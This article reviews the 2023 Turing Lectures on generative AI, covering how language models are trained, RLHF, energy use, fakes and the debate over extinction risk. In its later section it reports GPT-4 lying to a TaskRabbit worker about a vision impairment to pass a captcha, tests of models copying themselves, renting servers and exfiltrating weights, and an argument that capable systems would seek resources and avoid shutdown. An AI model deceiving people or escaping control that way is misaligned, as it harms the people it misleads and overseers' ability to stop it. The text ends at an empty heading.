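# The 2023 Turing Lectures on generative AI, "How AI broke the internet"

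## The series and Lapata's account of how language models work

The 2023 Turing Lectures, titled "How AI broke the internet", were three public talks on generative AI, meaning programs that produce new text, images, sound, video or code. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, held them with the Royal Institution, a London science charity, between September and December. People could attend at the Royal Institution's theatre or watch a livestream. The Alan Turing Institute has run Turing Lectures since 2016, according to the VoiceTube transcript of the final lecture.

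Mirella Lapata, professor of natural language processing at the University of Edinburgh, gave the first lecture, on what generative AI is. Mhairi Aitken, a sociologist and ethics fellow at the Turing Institute, spoke about its risks on 17 October, according to the Bayes Centre's *The Turing Lectures* listing. Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist, gave the last lecture, on the future of generative AI, on 6 December.

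The date of Lapata's lecture is uncertain. The Royal Institution's event page lists it as 22 September, but the description under the video of the lecture, *What is generative AI and how does it work?* (2023), gives 29 September. Both dates were Fridays, so the lecture may have been postponed by a week, or one of the dates may be a typing error.

The December talk was also the first Turing Lecture to double as a Discourse, a format the Royal Institution has used since 1825. According to the description of Wooldridge's *What's the future for generative AI?* (2023), a Discourse lasts exactly an hour, a bell marks its beginning and end, and the speaker starts at 7.30 sharp without an introduction. Staff lock the speaker in a room for the ten minutes before. In Searcys' *In Conversation with Katherine Mathieson, Director at the Royal Institution* (2024), Mathieson explains this as a reference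 to a 19th-century scientist who ran away because of stage fright.

### Predicting the next word

Lapata began by saying that generative AI is not new. Her examples were Google Translate, launched in 2006, Apple's voice assistant Siri, launched in 2011, and the autocomplete that phone keyboards had offered for years. Autocomplete is her best example because it predicts the next word, as ChatGPT does, on a smaller scale. Siri is probably the weakest, since in its early years it mostly matched a spoken request to a fixed action and a stock reply.

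According to Lapata, GPT-4, which the San Francisco company OpenAI announced in March 2023, was new in the range of tasks it could do. Google Translate only translates, while GPT-4 could draft an argument, write a program or lay out a web page, depending on the prompt (the text that a user types in). She added that GPT-4 could beat 90% of people on the SAT, the American university admissions test. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) supports that, with scores around the 93rd percentile in reading and writing and the 89th in mathematics. Her claim of "top marks" in law and medicine was less accurate. GPT-4 reached roughly the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, but it got 75% on a medical self-assessment. It also scored only between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on the advanced-placement exam in English literature.

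All of this rests on predicting the next word. A language model takes the words so far, which Lapata called the context, and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. In her example, the phrase "I want to" might continue with "shovel", "play", "swim" or "eat", and each choice leads to further options, such as "snow" after "shovel", "tennis" or "video" after "play", and "lots" or "fruit" after "eat".

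The slides for a near-identical talk, Lapata's *Large Language Models*, put the same idea as a formula. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence of words is a product of next-word probabilities:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Suppose a model gives "play" a probability of 0.3 after "I want to", and gives "tennis" 0.2 after "I want to play". Then "play tennis" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 after "I want to". The rule is exact, so a program that can only score the next word can still score or write an entire essay, one word at a time.

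Researchers used to get these probabilities by counting. They downloaded a lot of text, looked up how often "I want to" occurred, and tallied what followed. Counting fails as the context gets longer, because most twenty-word sentences have never occurred before and their count is zero. A neural network computes the probabilities from learned patterns instead, so it can handle a context that isn't in its training text.

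In this account, a prompt is just a context, and the answer is a likely continuation of it. Lapata concluded that such a model sometimes fails because it gives the most likely answer when the user needed a less likely one. This point matters for the later lectures.

### Hiding text and correcting the guess

Lapata described training as a recipe. Developers first collect a huge amount of text from Wikipedia, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, Reddit, and any other web sources they can legally use. They then cut off the end of a sentence, have the network compute probabilities for the missing words, and compare its guess with the actual words. If the guess was bad, they adjust the network. They repeat this over the whole collection, which takes months.

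She rightly called the cutting "the genius part". Most earlier machine learning needed people to label the examples, which is slow and costly. Here the removed words serve as the answers, so any page on the web can be used for training without labelling. This is called self-supervised learning.

Lapata did not explain how a program measures how bad a guess is. The usual measure, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next word. In her second example, "The colour of the sky is", the loss is 0.69 if the model gave "blue" a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave "blue" one chance in a hundred. The training program then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each of the network's adjustable numbers would lower the loss, and moves each number a tiny step that way. Training also gets more from each passage than her picture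 of truncated sentences suggests, because every word serves in turn as the hidden one, with everything before it as context.

### From 99 parameters to 175 billion

To show what the adjustable numbers are, Lapata drew a toy network with five input nodes, two middle layers of eight and four nodes, and three output nodes. Every node connects to every node in the next layer. Each connection carries a weight, a number that says how strongly one node affects another. Each node after the input also has a bias, a constant that shifts its result up or down whatever the inputs are. Weights and biases together are the network's parameters, and anyone can count them:

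- from 5 inputs to 8 nodes: 5 × 8 weights + 8 biases = 48
- from 8 nodes to 4: 8 × 4 + 4 = 36
- from 4 nodes to 3 outputs: 4 × 3 + 3 = 15

The total is 99. She asked the audience to keep that number in mind whenever they heard of a network with a billion parameters.

Real language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. The T in GPT, "generative pre-trained transformer", refers to this design. Text enters as vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for words or pieces of words (tokens). The vectors then pass through a stack of identical blocks. Lapata declined to explain what happens inside the blocks, and Wooldridge later said only that their main innovation was an "attention mechanism". Roughly, for each position in a text, attention computes how relevant every earlier position is and then adds in a blend of their vectors,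 weighted by relevance. In a sentence about a chicken that crossed the road because it was hungry, the vector for "it" can gain information from the vector for "chicken". After attention, each block runs the result through a small network much like the toy one.

Her counting rule carries over. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gives the dimensions: 96 blocks, with vectors of 12,288 numbers. The small network in each block widens from 12,288 nodes to 49,152 and narrows again, which takes 2 × 12,288 × 49,152 weights, about 1.2 billion. Attention needs four square grids of 12,288 by 12,288, another 0.6 billion. Ninety-six blocks of 1.8 billion make about 174 billion, and the table that turns tokens into vectors supplies most of what is missing from the published 175 billion. (Lapata told the audience that the transformer has eight blocks.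 Even the smallest model in the GPT-3 paper has twelve layers.)

### Her figures for size, text and cost

Lapata showed a graph of growth since 2018 that ended with GPT-4 at one trillion parameters, far below the human brain at 100 trillion. She warned that the brain was included only to give an idea of scale, but she presented the GPT-4 figure as fact when it was a guess. OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's size, training compute or dataset, citing competition and safety, and *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, a review from April 2026, still lists the parameter count among the details missing from OpenAI's report (*From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, 2026). The guess was not outlandish, since Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Large Language Models*, list a model from 2021, Switch-C, with 1.57 trillion parameters.

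Her figures for training text are worse, because neither can be right. She said that GPT-4 had processed "a few billion words" and that all the text humans have written came to about 100 billion. The transcript in *What is generative AI and how does it work?* (2024) and the other published transcript of Lapata's lecture agree on both numbers, so this is not one transcriber's mishearing. Wooldridge told his audience that GPT-3, the older and smaller model, had a training set of about 500 billion words. The datasets in the GPT-3 paper total 499 billion tokens, which are a little shorter than words, and OpenAI drew only 300 billion tokens from them during training. English Wikipedia alone accounts for 3 billion tokens, so "a few billion words" would mean that GPT-4 learned from little more text than Wikipedia contains. The filtered web pages in GPT-3's data, at 410 billion tokens, exceed her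 total for everything ever written.

The table lists her numbers beside published ones. The sizes of the first two GPT models come from *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* (2021).

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network | 2023 | 99 | none | Lapata |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 117 million | | *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* |
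| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | | *Survey of Generative Methods for Social Media Analysis* |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion tokens | Poole and Mackworth |
| GPT-4, as Lapata gave it | 2023 | 1 trillion | "a few billion words" | Lapata |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 2024 | 405 billion | 15 trillion tokens | Poole and Mackworth |

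Lapata most likely misstated both numbers by a factor of a thousand. A few trillion words would put GPT-4's training data between PaLM's and Llama 3.1's, as expected for a model of its date. If so, the error doesn't affect her argument, which depended on the ratio of the two numbers. She argued that the models were using up a noticeable share of existing text, and she expected progress to level off because retraining a model on text GPT had written brings diminishing returns.

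Lapata was also right that the field had paid too much attention to parameters and too little to text. Llama 3.1 has fewer parameters than PaLM but was trained on about nineteen times as much text.

Lapata said that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and that a mistake could waste $50 million. OpenAI's report gives neither the cost nor the amount of computation used, so her figure can't be checked against it. The report does support her point about caution. OpenAI wrote that extensive tuning is not feasible on a run of that size, so its engineers trained much smaller models first and extrapolated from them. They fitted the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c, in which L is the loss, C is the computation spent, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation was used. The curve was fitted to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's final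 loss.

### What size buys

Lapata explained what makes a language model good: "Size is all that matters, I'm afraid." She played an animation of a tree whose branches represent the tasks a model can do. The model can do a handful of tasks with 8 billion parameters, and the tree grows new branches for translation, summarisation, reading comprehension and other tasks as the count rises to 540 billion.

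The GPT-3 paper offers a fairly clean test of this, because OpenAI trained eight models of nearly the same design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same amount of text. On most tasks the scores rose smoothly with size, more like a tree growing taller than one sprouting branches. The larger models often gained much more than the smaller ones from a few worked examples in the prompt, which was a change in kind, or nearly one. They could pick up a task from the prompt alone, with no change to any parameter. GPT-3 still struggled with tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

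OpenAI used models with a thousandth of the computation to forecast GPT-4's success on most of a set of short programming problems. Yet the company conceded that some abilities remain hard to predict, citing a task called hindsight neglect, on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Lapata's tree is therefore right that models can do more as they grow, but it makes the progress look too orderly. A developer in 2023 could forecast quite precisely how much better the next model would predict text, but much less precisely what it would be able to do as a result.

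### Fine-tuning

Pre-training is the long first stage of training, on the large body of text. It produces a model that completes text, which is mostly not what people want. Given a question, such a model may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper.

The remedy is fine-tuning, which starts from the pre-trained parameters and continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Lapata first described a model fine-tuned on medical records, which can draft a diagnosis from a report. She then described fine-tuning on instructions, for which developers collect examples of what people ask for, such as "answer the question step by step", together with good responses. She put the number at almost 2,000. After this training, the model also follows instructions that were not in the set.

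"People think that GPT and all of these things are general purpose," Lapata said, but developers fine-tune them to be so. This is half right. The GPT-3 paper describes a model that was deliberately not fine-tuned, yet it translated, did arithmetic and answered questions when the prompt showed it how. Much of the generality was there before instruction tuning, which made it available to someone who simply types a request.

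### Helpful, honest and harmless

A model that follows instructions can still follow them badly, or follow ones it should refuse. Lapata called this the alignment problem, or how to build a system that behaves as a human wants. She expected the problem to persist. She described the aims using a framework credited on her slides to Askell and colleagues in 2021. A model should be helpful, doing the task and asking when the request is unclear; honest, giving accurate information and admitting uncertainty; and harmless, avoiding toxic or biased responses and declining to assist with dangerous activities.

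The method is more fine-tuning, this time on human preferences. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Lapata's example was "What causes the seasons to change?" One answer was "Changes occur all the time and it's an important aspect of life", and the other said that the tilt of the Earth's axis is the main cause. Both are fluent English, and a model trained only to continue text might produce either, but the human marks the second as good. Her example for honesty was whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. The bad answer is "No, it's impossible", and the good one says that the problem is very difficult and unsolved.

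In the lecture she went straight from these choices to training the model again, but her slides for the related talk include the steps between. About 40 annotators first write ideal answers to a selection of prompts, and developers fine-tune the model on those. Developers then use the choices between pairs to train a second model, the preference or reward model, to score any answer. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores, so if A scores 2 points higher, people should choose it about 88% of the time. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards answers with higher scores. This last step is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

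The slides raise, but do not answer, the questions of whose preferences are the target and how anyone determines "what they want". The seasons example also hides a further weakness, because everyone in the theatre could see which answer was better. When an annotator does not know the answer, the annotator may prefer a confident mistake to an honest "this is unsolved", and the reward model will then learn to score the mistake higher.

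OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this feedback training, which suggests that its knowledge came mainly from pre-training. The feedback training improved its factual accuracy on other tests and its adherence to the behaviour OpenAI wanted. These results closely fit Lapata's account, in which pre-training gives a model its abilities and fine-tuning shapes how it behaves.

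### What training has added since

That division no longer holds, because models now gain ability in the later stage of training too. Since late 2024 developers have put much effort into reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, especially mathematics problems with a known result and programs that must pass a set of tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, often with pages of working, and ordinary software checks each attempt. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more probable and the steps in failed attempts less probable. No annotator has to judge which answer is better, and training does not reward a wrong answer for sounding confident. Models trained this way work through a problem at length before they answer, and they solve problems that their pre-trained versions could not solve reliably.

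An early public example was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built in January 2025 on top of its pre-trained model V3. The total parameter count, which Lapata used as a measure of cost, is a poor measure for V3 because the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

The new method works only for tasks where somebody can specify how to check the answer. Good tests can verify a sorting program, but nobody has an equivalent for a condolence letter or advice about a job offer. For those tasks, developers still rely on some form of judgement about which of two answers is better, much as Lapata described.

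## Lapata and Aitken on the risks of generative AI

Lapata discussed the risks only in the last eight minutes of her lecture, *What is generative AI and how does it work?*, and spent three of those minutes on whether AI will kill everyone, according to the video's chapter times. Aitken spent the whole second lecture on the risks. Both doubted the warnings of extinction that were common in newspapers in 2023. Lapata thought the models were too weak to be that dangerous, and Aitken thought the warnings served the interests of the companies that build the models.

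### False statements and bias

Lapata began by saying that developers have little control over the web text used to train a model, so the model picks up the web's errors and prejudices. A live demonstration of ChatGPT had already shown the difficulty of checking its facts. Someone asked where Alan Turing went to school, and the program answered Sherborne School; King's College, Cambridge; and Princeton. The answer was correct, but Lapata didn't know that. She said "This is the problem" after having to ask whether anyone in the theatre could verify it.

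Her main example was a February 2023 tweet advertising Google's chatbot Bard. In it, Bard suggested discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to share with a nine-year-old, including that the telescope had taken the very first picture of a planet outside our solar system. The astrophysicist Grant Tremblay replied that other astronomers had done that in 2004. The mistake may well have come from the news coverage. NASA had announced in September 2022 that Webb had taken its own first direct image of such a planet, a statement that differs from Bard's by only a few words.

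Lapata said that the error wiped $100 billion off the value of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Her slides for the related talk list a 7.44% fall in the share price. Together, these figures imply that Alphabet was worth about $1.34 trillion before the fall. It is less certain that the error caused the fall. Google gave a presentation on its AI products that same day, which disappointed investors, and Microsoft had announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before. Investors were probably at least as worried about Google's position in search as about an error in one sentence on telescopes.

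Her examples of bias are weaker. In the demonstration, ChatGPT still had the Queen on the throne and Rishi Sunak as Chancellor. She called this historical bias, but it is just old information, because the model's training text ended in September 2021. She then showed that ChatGPT would tell a joke about men but refused to tell one about women, which she attributed to fine-tuning. If so, the unequal treatment came from the developers' attempt to correct for text from the web, which has plenty of jokes about women.

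She also showed a question about which of Trump, Hitler, Stalin and Mao was the worst dictator. ChatGPT would not choose, and Lapata presented this as a refusal to take a stance. But ChatGPT said all four were widely regarded as among the worst dictators in history, which is a stance on Trump that it seems to have picked up from the wording of the question.

### Energy

According to Lapata, a ChatGPT query takes 100 times as much energy as a Google search. She gave no source, and estimates at the time suggested a ratio closer to ten. Google said in 2009 that a search used 0.3 watt-hours, and the data scientist Alex de Vries estimated in 2023 that a ChatGPT request used about 3.

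Later figures are lower still. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. By these figures, an ordinary chatbot question uses about as much energy as a search did in 2009. Both companies have an interest in a low number, and Altman did not explain how he got his, but an error of a factor of 100 is hard to believe.

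The median also doesn't show how much energy the most demanding prompts use. Jegham and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, estimated that a long prompt to DeepSeek's R1, or to OpenAI's o3, a model of the same type, took more than 33 watt-hours, about 110 times the old figure for a search. So Lapata's ratio was wrong for the kind of question she had just typed on stage, but about right for a long prompt to a type of model that the public could not yet use.

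She put the emissions from training Llama 2, Meta's rival to GPT, at 539 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Meta published that figure for the whole family of Llama 2 models and said it had offset the emissions. The total is roughly what 500 passengers cause by flying from London to New York and back, which is small for an industrial product with users worldwide.

Lapata added that producing answers takes more energy than training. This is very likely true of all the answers combined, though obviously not of a single answer. Meta reported that training Llama 2 took 3.3 million hours of work on chips that draw up to 400 watts, or about 1.3 gigawatt-hours. That would be enough to answer 4.4 billion queries at 0.3 watt-hours each. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day, so it would exceed that number in two days. GPT-4 and its successors took far more energy to train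 than Llama 2, but people also use them for months.

### Jobs and fakes

Lapata said that "some jobs will be lost" and gave repetitive text writing as an example of work at risk. She quoted a prediction of 300 million jobs from the bank Goldman Sachs but immediately said she wasn't sure of it. She was right to hesitate, and the bank's claim was milder than it sounded in the lecture. Its economists wrote in March 2023 that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. They counted a job only to the extent that software could do its tasks, and they expected most of the workers affected to hand over only part of their work.

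Lapata gave three examples of fakes from the news. The first was a college student's blog that "apparently fooled everybody". She said the student had used ChatGPT, but the case sounds like that of Liam Porr, a Berkeley student who did this with GPT-3 in 2020, two years before ChatGPT existed. The second was an anonymous producer's song that imitated the voices of Drake and The Weeknd. The third was a picture of Donald Trump under arrest. Lapata asked the audience how anyone could tell it was fake, and the answer was that the hand was too short.

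That advice is out of date. Image generators now usually draw hands correctly, and anyone who learned in 2023 to look for odd fingers may be easier to fool today. The remaining option is to check where a picture came from, but this takes longer, and most people scrolling through a feed will not do it.

### The questions announced for Aitken's lecture

Aitken's lecture was also due to begin with fakes. A copy of the video page for *What is generative AI and how does it work?* lists a 48-minute recording of her talk, but no transcript seems to be in circulation. The announcement in the Bayes Centre's *Addressing the risks of generative AI* (2023) gives only the programme. It lists three kinds of misuse (disinformation campaigns, deepfakes and online harassment) and the question of whether generative AI is moving too fast for regulation to keep up. Aitken was to discuss what this means for safety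 online and offline, and how society might reduce the risks.

The evidence on disinformation is now much better than it was in 2023. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is worrying because a campaign can run a chatbot at any hour and in thousands of conversations at once.

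Secret persuasion works much less well than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. So the more serious danger, at least for political opinion, may be a chatbot that argues openly with people willing to listen. Neither result depends on the chatbot telling lies, so a rule against false content would miss much of the effect.

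Deepfakes and harassment have largely merged into one problem, the "nudification" app, which turns an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Such an app was already on sale in 2019. The European Union's ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In answer to the organisers' question, the law took seven years to catch up with this harm.

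The amendment that brought in the ban also delayed other parts of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems will now start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Most were due in August 2026. High-risk systems include software that sorts job applicants, helps the police or decides who gets credit.

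### Lapata's case against fear of extinction

Lapata was dismissive of the idea that AI might end humanity. While explaining how a language model works, she said developers have to give it a special marker for the end of a sentence. "I mean, they're kind of dumb, right?" she said, and wondered how anyone could expect one to take over the world. The joke is good, but it is a poor argument because the marker is a convention for formatting text, like a full stop, and we can infer very little from it about what a system that uses it can do.

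Near the end she set out her reasons more fully, starting with the views of Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web (she said the internet). She summarized him as saying that nobody knows what a superintelligent AI would look like, that there will probably be many intelligent AIs, and that many will be helpful but some may fall into the hands of people who want to do harm. She agreed with him that it is easier to limit the harm than to prevent such systems from existing. This is a strange argument for calm. We can't know that a superintelligence would be safe if we don't know what it would look like, and Berners-Lee, as quoted on her slide, assumes that "rogue A.I. systems" will exist.

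Her only experimental evidence was a test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. "It cannot," she said, adding that it had failed every task, such as setting up an open-source language model on a new server. Both in the lecture and on Lapata's slide for the related talk, she credited the work to the Australian Research Council, a government body that funds university research. The testers were in fact the Alignment Research Center, a small Californian non-profit with the same initials, as OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 shows.

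She also understated the work by calling it a survey of a hypothetical scenario. The testers connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. They tested whether such a system, running on a cloud computing service with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust. They found it ineffective. But they had worked with early versions of the model and had not fine-tuned it for the task, and OpenAI warned that fine-tuning could change the result.

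The best-known episode from the test supports Lapata up to a point. GPT-4 needed a person to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it told a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has retold this as a story about a scheming machine. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives a more sober version, in which GPT-4 lost track of the job halfway through and the human testers had to nudge it along. It adds that a vision impairment is a likely reason for someone to need help with a captcha, so a program that produces likely text would come up with it. That explains where the lie came from, but the lie is still just as useful to a program that needs to get past a captcha.

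The test covered one model in early 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same abilities in 2025 using a set of tasks called RepliBench. It found that the best models could rent servers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy a model's parameters out of a weakly protected system. They still struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Models have improved a great deal since then. The best ones now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and setting up an open-source model on a server is a much smaller job. None of this proves that a model could survive on its own outside a laboratory, but it is no longer safe to say that it couldn't.

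Lapata then asked whether AI or climate change was the bigger threat to mankind, and argued that climate change would wipe everyone out before AI became superintelligent. Climate scientists expect enormous damage from warming, but few expect human extinction, let alone within the few decades in which many AI researchers think superintelligence could arrive. Even if she were right about the order, the threat from climate change would not remove the reason to guard against the threat from AI.

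Her last reason was that societies regulate dangerous technology. "Regulation is coming," she said, giving nuclear energy as an example. Nuclear power is strictly controlled, but largely because people took the possibility of disaster seriously, which is what those who fear extinction from AI are asking for. Climate change, which she herself used as a comparison, is a counterexample. It comes mostly from burning coal, oil and gas, a risky technology that governments have failed to restrain for decades after scientists warned them.

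### Aitken and the charge of distraction

Aitken's objection to talk of extinction was more political. On 30 May 2023, less than five months before her lecture, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* called for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Science Media Centre, which supplies British journalists with comments from scientists, published responses in its *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*. There, Aitken called the idea of AI surpassing and threatening humans "unrealistic". She noted that such claims increasingly came from big technology companies and called them "a distraction technique", because treating AI itself as the danger draws attention away from the people and organisations that design and sell it. She thought this especially harmful while governments were still drafting their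 rules.

She made the same case in *New Scientist* that June, writing that the claims were frightening because they were "reshaping and redirecting conversations" about AI. Thinking Digital's organisers give a different motive in their summary of another of her talks, the undated *What We’re Getting Wrong About the Real Threats of AI*, where they write that sensational stories bring news outlets views and revenue.

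Aitken was right that company heads, including Altman, had signed, but many of the signatories had no AI products to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern neural networks possible, had left Google that month so that he could speak freely about the dangers. The Center for AI Safety also lists Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who was affiliated with Lapata's university, the University of Edinburgh, and Aitken's institute, the Alan Turing Institute. Even if a company had a selfish motive for making the claim, the claim could still be true.

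Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at Bath, made a better objection in the same set of responses. He complained that the statement gave no hint of how AI could kill eight billion people, and he thought its signatories owed the public an explanation. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor at Gresham College, sketched one. He compared superintelligent AI to a large number of very clever aliens with internet access, who might design a series of deadly viruses and find a way to have them made. He argued that it is prudent to treat this as a threat if nobody can prove it impossible. As it stands, this argument would justify treating almost any imagined danger as a threat, because hardly anything can be proved impossible.

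Hinton and others have made a fuller argument that does not depend on AI being malicious or conscious. Companies are trying to build systems that pursue goals over many steps and do so better than people. Training gives systems those goals only roughly, and nobody can reliably inspect the result. Money, computing power and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to seek them, and people might not be able to stop it. Every step of this argument is open to dispute, especially how capable the systems will become. But Aitken's reply in 2023, that AI systems are "computer programmes that do what they are programmed to do", does not answer it. Bard made a mistake about a telescope that nobody had programmed it to make. Lapata had told her audience that getting models to do what people want was a problem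 that "will not leave us", and it would hardly be a problem if Aitken's description were accurate.

Those who worry about extinction also want to hold AI developers accountable, much as Aitken does. In May 2024, 25 academics, including Hinton, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the late psychologist Daniel Kahneman, set out what governments should do about advanced AI. According to the University of Oxford (2024), they asked for expert oversight bodies that could act fast, with far more money than currently planned. Tony Cohn of Leeds, who worked part of his time at the Turing Institute, had also shown that concern about present harms and concern about future AI can go together. He told the Science Media Centre that human-level AI was not imminent and that fake news was the real concern today, but that the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now".

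Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read different accounts of AI, some about catastrophe, and then said how much various risks worried them. Those who read the dramatic warnings were just as concerned about problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes does not seem to be an ally of the people who fear extinction. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out, in a somewhat irritated tone, that she announced the result with the phrase "sci-fi doom".

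However, the experiments measured ordinary people's opinions after they read a short text, and Aitken was mainly worried about regulators. The evidence about regulators is mixed. Two weeks after her lecture, the British government held its AI Safety Summit, where three of the four discussions of risk were about extreme dangers and one was about issues such as democracy and fairness. That is roughly what she had feared, although the government said other bodies were already dealing with the remaining risks. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the same week, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs at length. When the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, including hiring and credit software, in 2026, the delay had little to do with fear of extinction and was justified by concerns about competitiveness, the burden on business and unfinished technical standards.

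## Wooldridge on limits, general AI and consciousness

Wooldridge argued that recent progress in AI had come more from data and computing power than from new science. "I'd rather the advances had come through core science," he said, according to the VoiceTube transcript. He had trained in symbolic AI, whose researchers write down knowledge and rules of reasoning in languages a little like human ones. As a doctoral student in the late 1980s, he shared an office computer with several other people, which gave him enough computing power for leading research.

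Wooldridge said that symbolic AI treats intelligence as a problem of knowledge, while the present approach, which he called "big AI", treats it as a problem of data. He credited GPT-3 partly to the transformer but thought scale was just as important. He said no British or American university could build such a model from scratch.

Wooldridge cited the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which he summed up as throwing ten times more data and computing power at a problem. Sutton's 2019 essay is mostly about computing power. Sutton argues that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. One of his examples is the board game Go, where programs improved by playing against themselves. The distinction between data and computing power matters more now than in 2023, because developers who train a model on problems with checkable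 answers use computing power to generate and check its attempts, and need no new text from the web.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of big AI, thinks the gains from scaling are running out. In *75 Years of the Turing Test*, malm writes that Marcus cited OpenAI's troubled launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 as proof. Models have improved a great deal since then, so he was at least too early.

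Wooldridge made a slip when illustrating the scale of GPT-3's training text. He said that someone reading a thousand words an hour would need more than a thousand years to read its 500 billion words. At that speed it would take 500 million hours, or about 57,000 years without a break. He probably meant a thousand words a minute, which is faster than most people read but gives about 950 years.

He also said that GPT-3's 175 billion parameters were not far off the brain's 86 billion neurons. But nearly all parameters are weights on connections, so the fair comparison is with the brain's connections. He gave a figure of up to 8,000 connections per neuron, which means the brain could have almost 700 trillion, about 4,000 times as many as GPT-3 had parameters.

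### Eight questions for GPT-3

GPT-3's common sense surprised Wooldridge. Davis and Marcus (2015) had called progress in this area "extremely slow", and gave examples of questions computers could not handle, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Wooldridge showed eight questions from a 1990s test, with GPT-3's answers.

GPT-3 answered five questions correctly. One question made Tom three inches taller than Dick and Harry two inches shorter than Dick, and GPT-3 put the difference between Tom and Harry at five inches. It also answered that Tom can't be taller than himself, that a sister can be taller than a brother, that fish can't run, and that you must unlock a locked door before opening it. But it wrongly answered that two siblings can each be taller than the other, that north is usually on the left of a map, and that cars came before ships.

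This is a small test, and half of the questions have yes-or-no answers. Random guessing would get two of those four right on average, and GPT-3 got three. The sum about heights is better evidence. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) describes a larger set of 157 tests from 2020, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Davis and Marcus were critics of GPT-3 and may have picked harder questions, but their 45% is probably a fairer estimate of its success rate than Wooldridge's 63%.

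Wooldridge exaggerated when he said that before June 2020 there was no AI system anyone could try the test on. His questions probably come from a list that the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt drew up in 1994 for Cyc, a symbolic AI project. ChatGPT also made mistakes on Pratt's list. In *AI humor of the day*, a forum thread from early 2023, programmers laughed at its answer that San Francisco is not west of New York.

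Nobody had trained GPT-3 to answer such questions, and Wooldridge called such abilities "emergent", meaning that nobody designed the system to have them. GPT-3 certainly had emergent abilities in that sense, but other researchers use the word for abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, which is a stronger claim and needs different evidence. Wooldridge also warned that a test may already be in the training data. Pratt's list had been online for years, although GPT-3's three mistakes suggest that it hadn't memorised the answers.

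The examples were three and a half years old at the time of the lecture. GPT-4 had been out since March 2023, but Wooldridge didn't show how it did on them. Even Marcus, in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, concedes that newer models no longer make those specific mistakes.

### Plausible mistakes

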